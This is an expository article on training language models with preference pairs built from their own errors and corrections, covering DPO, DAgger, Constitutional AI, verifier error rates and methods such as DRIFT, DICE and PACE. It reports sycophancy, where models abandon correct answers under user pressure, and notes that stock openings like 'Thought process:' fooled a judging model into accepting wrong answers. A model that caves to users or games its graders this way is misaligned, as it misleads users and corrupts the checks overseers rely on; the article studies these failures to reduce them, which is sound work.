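# Preference training on a language model's own errors and their corrections

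## What these preference pairs are and where the idea came from

Preference training fine-tunes a large language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair is marked as better, and training shifts the model towards that answer and away from the other. In many datasets, people or other models wrote both answers. In the approach described below, the worse answer is a mistake the model itself made, and the better answer corrects it. Researchers have tried versions of this approach on mathematical reasoning, instructions with many constraints, harmful answers and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth.

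Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, give a simple case of sycophancy. A user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation, and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user doubts this without giving evidence and asks whether the model is sure. The model then says Canty is a poet. To turn this failure into training data, a developer can use the conversation through the user's objection as the prompt. The developer then has a person, a stronger model, or the same model given the right answer rewrite the last reply so that it stands by "musician". The two replies are stored as a pair, with the rewritten one marked as better.

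Such failures are common, but their frequency varies between models. When the user named a wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers, averaged over four question sets, while Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1%. A collection of Llama's failures would therefore represent Qwen's poorly.

The model under training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It defines a probability distribution, π(y|x), over answers y to a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. *On-policy data* are answers sampled from the policy at or near its current state. *Off-policy data* come from people, other models,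 or a much earlier version of the same model. A *static dataset* is a set of pairs that developers assemble before training and never regenerate. It may start out on-policy if the model wrote the answers, then become off-policy as training changes the model.

The preference data for OLMo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, are static and mostly off-policy. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), most of the pairs match a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so OLMo 3 wrote neither. OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces most of the rise to these Qwen pairs, even though a judging model had labelled fewer than 1% of the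 data as sycophantic. OLMo 3 seems to have learned a difference between the two Qwen models that nobody meant to teach it.

Static data can also become outdated. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that old data can reduce a model's capability and teach it outdated rules about how to respond, and that training on the model's own responses avoids both problems. Their method trains the model to answer consistently when prompts are altered. It doesn't use preference pairs, so their work supports using fresh data but doesn't test training on corrections.

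### Mined, corrected and mixed-source pairs

Studies that train on "self-generated" preferences often mean quite different things by it, and the differences matter for reading their results.

In a *mined pair*, both answers are unedited samples from the model, one good and one bad. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sample two solutions to a mathematics problem and pair them if one is right and the other wrong. Other methods sample 8 or 16 solutions to raise the chance of finding a right one. Mining depends on the model already succeeding occasionally.

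A *corrected pair* can be made even when both of the model's sampled solutions are wrong. The same method shows the model its failed attempt and the true answer, then has it find the error in its reasoning and write a corrected solution. The corrected solution becomes the chosen answer, and the failed attempt becomes the rejected one. Rao and colleagues expect the two texts to share much of their structure and diverge at the critical error, which would make the comparison more informative than one between a solution that happened to be correct and an unrelated failure.

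A *mixed-source pair* has the model's own answer on the rejected side and an independently written answer on the chosen side. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) noted in passing in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that one can create comparison data by pairing expert examples with samples from a model. A later method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), does this in repeated rounds. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that SPIN always treats the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's fresh sample as the rejected one. SPIN does not check whether the sample is wrong, so the rejected answer is on-policy but is an error only in the sense that it is not the demonstration.

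A developer can also target a known failing without collecting any of the model's errors. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes pairs built from a trivia dataset, in which the user states a wrong answer and asks whether it is correct. The chosen reply disagrees and gives the right answer, while the rejected reply says yes. In an equal number of pairs, the user states the right answer, so that the model doesn't just learn to disagree. The lesson is similar to the one in the Canty example, but the wrong answers come from the dataset, whether or not the model would have accepted them.

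### From a preference to a loss

To train on a pair, one needs a numerical account of what it means to prefer one answer to another. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y). If two answers y₁ and y₂ have the rewards r₁ and r₂, a judge prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

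The sign ≻ means "is judged better than", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins about 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to such judgements and then train the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the starting model. That copy is the *reference model*, π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known best solution: the ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model,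 multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. In practice Z(x) is too expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and both answers in a pair share a prompt. When the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

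$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here π_θ is the policy, and θ are the parameters that training adjusts. D is the dataset of pairs, and E is an average over it. The chosen answer is y_w (w for "win") and the rejected answer is y_l (l for "lose"). The ratio ρ(y) compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. The positive number β sets how strongly the penalty ties the policy to the reference model.

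The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both ratios equal one and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whatever the answers are. If β is 0.1 and the policy then doubles the probability of the "musician" reply and halves that of the "poet" reply, the loss on that pair drops to about 0.626. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

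The DPO formula does not depend on who wrote the answers, so it works with mined, corrected and mixed-source pairs, including pairs the model had no part in producing. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with samples from the reference model and human labels, but they add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. The case for using the model's own errors therefore has to rest on something other than the formula.

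### Correcting a learner where its mistakes lead

One source for that case is imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The obvious method is to record what the expert does in each situation and train the learner to do the same. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why this can go badly in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner practises only in situations that the expert reached. Once it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation the expert never reached, where it makes more mistakes because it has no example to follow.

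The argument can be put in numbers. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π, with π* for the expert. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step in situations that the expert visits. The chance of a first slip somewhere along the way is at most about Tε, and that slip may spoil up to T steps. This gives the bound

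$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon,$$

and there are problems on which the damage really does grow with the square of T. Now measure ε in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first bound allows 100 extra mistakes, or one at every step. The second allows one if u is 1. This improvement depends on recovery being possible. If one wrong action ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

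Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself encounters. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, it attempts the task, the expert states what it would have done in each situation that arose, and the learner retrains on these new examples and all the earlier ones. After enough rounds (roughly proportional to uT), at least one of the resulting policies satisfies the second bound up to a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy over all the situations collected.

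In a kart-racing game, more expert laps did not improve ordinary imitation, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary learner often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never covered the position right beside one. The third test, handwriting recognition, is the closest to text generation because the program read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input to the next. Accuracy was 83.6% when the previous letter was always correct in training and 85.5% with DAgger, a much smaller gain than in the games.

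A language model is in a similar position, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. But DAgger's expert labels each step, whereas the usual corrected pair compares two complete answers. *BOUND* (2026) is closer to DAgger. When a search agent's run ends in a wrong answer, a teacher model looks for a faulty step and supplies a replacement, and the pair contrasts the two steps in the situation the agent had actually reached. Zeng and colleagues report a more recent theoretical result in which plain imitation has guarantees that do not worsen over long tasks, provided that training minimises its loss exactly. Training a neural network does not ensure this, and they know of no study of how falling short of the exact minimum affects performance. DAgger is therefore a good reason to expect that on-policy corrections help language models, but it does not show how much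 they help.

### Constitutional AI

A second line of work removed DAgger's need for an available expert by having the model correct its own answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, the model was asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and recommended an app. When the researchers told it to identify what was harmful in its reply, it wrote that the intrusion would violate the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the reply, and it advised against the attempt. Each round used a randomly chosen principle from a list of 16, the "constitution" of the title, and the researchers collected four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated,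 but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

Bai and colleagues used the revisions as examples for ordinary supervised training, mixed with helpful answers to harmless prompts, rather than training a model to prefer each revision to the answer it replaced. They trained a fresh pretrained model on these examples, not the one that had made the errors. The newly trained model then generated two separate answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judged which better fitted a principle. These comparisons were mined pairs, in the terms above. Together with human judgements of helpfulness, they were used to train a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues had an on-policy reason for sampling the answers from the newly trained model. Reinforcement learning would start from that model, so the preference model would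 be judging answers much like those it had trained on, at least early in the run.

DPO made the later stages simpler, and *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes a replication on Llama 3-8B that uses DPO instead of a separate reward model. *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) took the further step of pairing an original answer with its revision. A teacher model answered, criticised its answer and revised it, and the revision became the chosen answer and the first attempt the rejected one. These pairs were off-policy for the student, a different model trained on them, because the errors were the teacher's.

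### The full loop

The following procedure combines DAgger's repeated rounds with self-revision and the DPO loss. Published methods often leave out or merge some of its steps.

1. The developer samples answers to a set of prompts from the current policy.
2. A *verifier* detects the failures. This can be any check that marks an answer right or wrong, such as an answer key, a unit test or a judging model. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a selective version that concentrates on near misses, answers that satisfy at least half of a prompt's checkable constraints but not all of them.
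3. A person, a teacher model or the policy itself corrects each failure, usually with help that the policy lacked the first time, such as the right answer or a hint.
4. A second check removes bad corrections. In Gallego's safety experiment about 18% of the revised answers still failed the safety filter, so this step is hardly a formality.
5. The developer pairs each surviving correction, as the chosen answer, with the error that it repairs.
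6. The policy trains on the pairs, with the DPO loss or a relative of it.
7. The developer samples again from the updated policy. Some of the old errors will have gone and new ones may have appeared, so pairs from the first round gradually turn into off-policy data, and methods differ in how soon they replace them.

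## Collecting and labelling the model's failures

The first two steps of the loop, sampling answers and detecting the bad ones, determine which of a model's mistakes training can use. A mistake can't enter a pair if it never appears in the samples or if the verifier marks it as correct.

### Sampling until the model fails

The simplest way to find errors is to put the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness that its answers vary. Suppose an answer to a given prompt fails with probability f, and the samples are independent. All N of them fail with probability f^N, and all succeed with probability (1 − f)^N. A mined pair needs at least one of each, so the chance of getting one is

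$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - f^N - (1-f)^N.$$

A corrected pair needs only a failure. If every correction worked, the chance of getting one would be 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Failure rate f | Mined pair, N = 2 | Mined pair, N = 16 | Corrected pair, N = 2 | Corrected pair, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 15% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 81% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99% | 75% | over 99% |
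| 0.01 | 2% | 15% | 2% | 15% |

Mining works poorly both when the model nearly always fails and when it rarely fails. Correction helps only in the first case, because in the second there are few errors to correct. At a failure rate of 1%, a developer needs about 300 samples of a prompt for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The formula applies to a single prompt, so putting a model's average failure rate into it overstates the yield. If a model always fails on 90% of prompts and always succeeds on the rest, its average failure rate is 0.9, but no amount of sampling will produce a mined pair. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that methods that compare a group of answers to one prompt learn nothing when all the answers earn the same reward, and that such groups are common.

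Choosing better prompts can take less compute than drawing more samples. The best prompts for mining failures are those on which the model fails about half the time. Pressure, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, can also raise the failure rate on questions that the model would otherwise get right. Qwen3-8B gives in to a user's wrong suggestion 17.1% of the time, and at that rate 16 attempts per question would catch at least one failure on up to 95% of such questions. However, errors made under pressure may not resemble those that ordinary users encounter.

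### Dissatisfied users

Conversations with real users avoid that problem, since people complain about what actually went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 109 conversations from two public collections and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to fix it, or asked for something it had left out.

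These complaints make noisy labels. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, about 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that did. Praise is unreliable too, because some users praise a model for going along with a harmful request. A complaint also doesn't always mean that the answer was bad. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says that it should be vegan. In that study, a model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

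*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models on replies that users complained about. Its data came from WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT in which GPT-4 had marked signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 12% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In 491 cases, a complaint had led to a revised reply that pleased the user, and Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models on these before-and-after pairs. In each later round, they used the reply that had displeased the user as the rejected answer. The current Qwen model wrote the chosen answer after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to do better. They then trained the model on these new pairs with the DPO loss.

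ChatGPT wrote the rejected answers, so they were off-policy for Qwen. DRIFT therefore reverses the mixed-source pair, treating the model's own answer as chosen and another model's as rejected. It also does not check that the new answer is better than the rejected one.

After two rounds of DRIFT on about 11,000 complaints, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that sampled both answers from the current model ended at 46.2. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares answers with those of a reference model, the DRIFT model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but much of that gain came from longer answers. Corrected for length, the win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, and training on the 491 starting pairs alone had already brought it to 42.1%.

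The complaints themselves probably contributed little to DRIFT's results. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint and the instruction from the model as it wrote the chosen answers, it still scored 51.0 on WildBench. DRIFT also worked on UltraFeedback, a dataset without user complaints in which GPT-4 had scored answers from several models. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.3 with UltraFeedback and 58.3 with the complaints. Wang and colleagues think that keeping the bad answers fixed helps because it stops the two answers in each pair from becoming too alike as the model improves. That would explain the results on both datasets, but it makes DRIFT weak evidence that training on a model's own errors helps.

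### Inserting errors on purpose

A developer who can't find enough failures can create them. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) told a model to take a good answer and insert a factual or calculation mistake, a logical flaw, or an invented detail. The result is a pair like an error and its correction, except that the good answer came first and the model made the error on request.

The good answers came from UltraFeedback, and the training used KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven test scores rose from 64.3 to 70.2, compared with 65.7 when it was trained with UltraFeedback's original rejected answers. With the DPO loss, the corresponding averages were 69.4 and 64.8. Results for Llama3-8B were more mixed. Its average rose from 57.3 to 60.9 because one truthfulness score went from 36.2 to 55.0, while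 its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 68.5 to 62.9.

The severity of the errors also mattered, and a rejected answer apparently has to be partly right to be useful. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, rejected answers with many errors but some correct content raised the average to 68.5, while those that were almost entirely wrong left it at 64.4, no better than before training.

The original rejected answers in these comparisons came from other models, and some were hardly worse than the chosen ones. So Rao, Liao and colleagues showed that training on clear, deliberate errors works better than training on a dataset with unclear labels. They didn't compare inserted errors with the trained model's own mistakes.

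Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, came closer to that test, although they used supervised training instead of preference pairs. They taught small models to notice and repair a mistake partway through a worked solution. One-fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. To check whether the inserted errors were realistic, they collected 100 multiplication solutions in which a copy of each model, trained only on clean solutions, had made an error. For gemma-3, the program that inserted errors exactly reproduced 99 of the 100 natural errors at least once in 10,000 tries.

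Wu and colleagues found that gemma-3 recognised 83% of inserted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. They conclude that natural errors depend on their context. An inserted error can land on any step, including easy ones, whereas a model's own errors tend to come where it is already confused. Preference training might be less affected, since it doesn't require the model to spot an error in the middle of an answer, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a realistic list of errors can replace the model's own.

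### What each kind of label misses

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). In a mined pair, a false positive can put a wrong answer on the chosen side, and a false negative can put a right one on the rejected side. When a developer is collecting errors to correct, a false positive leaves an error out of the collection, and a false negative sends a right answer for correction.

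Most labelling errors from answer keys are false negatives, meaning correct answers marked wrong. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key lists "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that false negatives become a bigger problem as the model being trained gets stronger. Answer keys also miss faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

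Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept programs that are wrong. An 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. But which error is more likely depends on who wrote the tests. In another study in the survey, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

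Judging models usually err towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges are easy to fool. Single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought process:" got wrong answers past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average. A reward model, which gives a score instead of a written verdict, can be far stricter. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

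How much these error rates matter depends on how often the model fails. A rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. On prompts where the model fails 1% of the time, a checker with those rates would flag about 11 answers in every 100, and only one of them would be a real failure. Finding rare failures therefore requires a checker that seldom rejects right answers. Mining hard prompts requires one that seldom accepts wrong answers. On prompts where the model fails 90% of the time, the judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers would accept about 39 answers in every 100, of which only about 8 would be right.

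These calculations make the overly simple assumption that a verifier errs equally often on every prompt. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Drawing more samples doesn't average the mistakes away, because a verifier that misjudges one answer to a prompt is likely to misjudge others. Adding judges also helps less than one might hope, since according to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading judging models together were worth about two independent votes.

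Judges also have trouble recognising a successful correction, apparently because a capable model's failed revision can look as good as a real repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted faults into good answers and had models revise them, with and without feedback from a simulated user. For cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the repaired answer 80.9% of the time when the small Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but only 54.6% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had.

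### Labels from the model itself

A model trained with DPO can also label its own answers. The model and its reference model together give an *implicit reward*, β log(π/π_ref), for any answer. This reward is high for answers that training has made more likely.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, ranked a model's own answers by implicit reward in an early method called DICE. In each round, the current model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The one with the highest implicit reward became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. These are mined pairs, but the labels only rank the answers. Ranking therefore always yields a pair, without needing both correct and incorrect answers, but the rejected answer may not be an error.

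The raw labels favoured longer answers, with chosen answers averaging 1,031 characters more than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length and tuned it until the average difference was close to zero. To keep the model from only reinforcing what it had already learned, they also reused older data, which made up half of the training mix in the best setting they found for Zephyr-7B. They describe the older data as human preferences, but it came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored.

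Two rounds of DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. Training Zephyr for two rounds on the old data alone lowered its win rate to 5.0%. The length penalty was essential. In Zephyr's first round, DICE reached 13.3% with neither penalty nor replay, 18.9% with the penalty alone and 19.0% with both. Gains did not continue beyond three rounds, and wrong labels can do more damage with each round.

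On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. This is surprising because implicit rewards often do worse than separate reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this weakness to a reliance on particular words. Training that raises the reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In their tests, implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. DICE may have been less affected because the model was scoring text in its own style.

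A model can learn to judge answers that it can't produce. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, although the model could not generate a single valid route. General-purpose judges, however, seem to be less accurate on faults they can't fix unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, and 72.2% for those it could fix only with feedback. A model that labels its own failures may therefore be least reliable on the ones it can't fix alone, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

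### A failure that is easy to recognise

Labelling is simpler when a failure looks nothing like a good answer. Dharma-AI's *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots*, a June 2026 post on Hugging Face, describes a model that transcribes scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. The model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words until it reaches its length limit. Developers often discard such output, but Dharma-AI kept it as rejected answers for DPO.

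*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) collected transcriptions of 23,726 pages from each of four fine-tuned models and added a reference transcription of each page as a fifth candidate. A large judging model scored the candidates for completeness, accuracy and format. The five candidates gave ten possible pairs per page, or 237,260 in total, and filtering left 49,170. The scale helps with rare failures because even if only 1% of the roughly 95,000 model transcriptions were loops, there would be about 950 of them.

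DPO reduced looping in all five models that Cardoso and colleagues trained this way, by 59.4% on average. The largest reduction, 87.6%, is based on few cases, since the model went from eight loops to one in a test of only 496 pages. The reduction for gemma-3-4b, from 80 looping pages to 20, is more reliable. Transcription quality held steady or improved slightly in four of the models, but fell from 0.819 to 0.793 in the fifth.

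The post describes the rejected answers as the model's own failures, but the pairs came from the pooled output of four models and were used to train five. At least one model therefore improved without any of its own errors in the data. For a failure as uniform as a repetition loop, it may not matter much which model produced the example.

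## Producing and checking the corrected answer

After finding a failure, the developer needs a better answer to pair with it. The model that just failed can't be relied on to write one, so the corrector needs something that the first attempt lacked. This can be a set of written principles, the correct answer, training in how to revise, a stronger model's ability, or a person's judgement.

### Asking the model to look again

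The simplest way to get corrections is to ask the same model to check its work. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review their own answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions without outside help. Accuracy usually fell, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed mistakes. In some earlier reports of successful self-correction, researchers had used the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

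A developer building training data often has the right answers and can limit revision to answers known to be wrong. That removes the risk of spoiling a good answer, but the model still has to find a better one, which newer models can sometimes do. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash repaired some inserted faults unaided and others only after feedback. Developers can also train models to correct themselves in use, which is a separate line of work.

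Written principles give the model only weak help, since they describe what to look for but not what the answer should be. That may be enough for harmful answers. In the wifi example from Constitutional AI, the model could explain what was wrong with its reply as soon as it was prompted to, so it seems to have needed a reminder more than new knowledge. Principles help less with a mistake in a long calculation, because no general principle identifies the faulty step.

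### Showing the model the right answer

PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), the method that Rao and colleagues introduce in *Mining or Synthesis?*, gives the model much more information for writing a correction: the problem, its first failed solution and the true answer. The model then writes a new step-by-step solution that ends in that answer. PACE asks for a correction only when two sampled solutions are both wrong. If only one is right, it pairs that solution with the wrong one, and if both are right, it discards the problem.

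Rao and colleagues say that the model identifies where its reasoning went wrong in this step, but the prompt they print tells it not to explain why the earlier attempt was wrong. Any diagnosis has to happen implicitly while the model writes the new solution.

A model that knows the answer can write steps that don't lead to it. PACE therefore removes the final answer from the corrected solution, gives the model the problem and the remaining reasoning, and has it complete the solution again. If the model reaches the correct answer, PACE uses the corrected solution as the chosen response; otherwise, PACE discards it.

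This check tests whether the reasoning leads the model to the answer, not whether each step is sound. In one printed example, b = −1 and 2b = −a. The correction writes 2b = a instead, then states that a = 2, which is true but doesn't follow from the equation it wrote. The later steps reach the correct result, √5, and the flawed solution serves as the preferred response in the pair. The solution also states √5 twice in its last steps before giving the final answer, so removing only the final answer would leave the result visible.

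The rejected answer is the one of the two failed solutions that the model assigns the higher probability. The correction always revises the first failed solution, so in about half of these pairs the rejected answer is not the text that was revised. Those pairs still contain a wrong and a correct solution to the same problem, but there is less reason to expect the two to follow similar steps up to the critical mistake.

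If C_gen is the cost of writing one solution and C_refine the cost of writing one correction, the expected cost per problem is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = 2\,C_{\text{gen}} + P(\text{both wrong}) \cdot C_{\text{refine}}.$$

When the formula's two compute terms are equal, PACE needs two to three generations per problem. Sixteen-sample mining always needs 16, which is 5.3 times PACE's maximum. The formula omits the short extra generation for the check, but the measured saving was still close to the prediction. Sixteen-sample mining took 4.2 to 5.2 times as long as PACE per problem on the three main models.

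### The case against drawing more samples

A developer could also respond to two failures by sampling until the model succeeds. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes the data worse as well as more expensive. Let α be the chance that an attempt at a given problem is right, and ε the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. If the verifier accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

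$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}.$$

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time, and 31% are wrong on one that it solves a tenth of the time. Drawing more samples does not change this share for any single problem, but it adds harder problems to the dataset that would have had no accepted answer with fewer samples. Their accepted answers are the most likely to be wrong.

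To test this, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem and compared the final answers with an answer key. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each solution came from.

- Where the first two attempts included both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were false positives.
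- Where it took three or four attempts to get an accepted solution, 35% were.
- Where it took five to eight, 49% were.

All these solutions matched the answer key, so the graders must have objected to the reasoning or, occasionally, to the key itself. Models used as judges rejected far fewer solutions. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the three rates were 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%.

The trend supports the argument, but the 28% also raises a concern about PACE, because its mined pairs come from two attempts and it checks the reasoning only in corrections. The mathematicians did not grade any corrections, which are solutions to problems the model had just failed twice. It would be useful to know whether these are any sounder than a right answer found on the eighth attempt.

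The other argument holds even if the verifier is perfect. A right answer that turns up once in N attempts has a probability of roughly 1/N, and making it common requires a large change to the model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To raise the success rate on such a problem to η, training must move the model by at least about

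$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \gtrsim \eta \log N - H(\eta),$$

where H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η). For a target of 90%, the exact minimum is 0.37 if the model starts out right half the time and 2.18 if it starts out right one time in 16. Rao and colleagues see the larger shift as a source of unstable training.

This bound is a reason to avoid hard problems, but not a reason to prefer correction to mining, because it depends only on the starting and final success rates, not on who wrote the right answer. PACE writes corrections for problems that the model tends to fail, so the same minimum applies to them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measured divergence was 0.0029 after PACE, 0.0031 after two-sample mining and 0.0071 after 16-sample mining. The 16-sample run also used about three times as many pairs as either of the others, which could account for part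 of the difference.

### How much the corrections add

PACE scored higher than 16-sample mining on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while using fewer than half as many training pairs. The table gives average scores over five mathematics test sets, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Mining, N = 2 | Mining, N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 (5,246) | 20.7 (16,241) | 22.2 (6,197) |
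| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 (3,479) | 57.8 (8,964) | 57.5 (10,717) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 (3,403) | 56.9 (10,543) | 57.6 (9,028) |

Two-sample mining is the fairer comparison for judging correction, because PACE does the same mining and then adds corrections. The corrections added 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama they added 0.5 points, no more than the standard deviation across three training runs, so most of the improvement there came from ordinary mined pairs. Because 16-sample mining did poorly on Llama, comparing PACE with it there makes PACE look stronger than it is.

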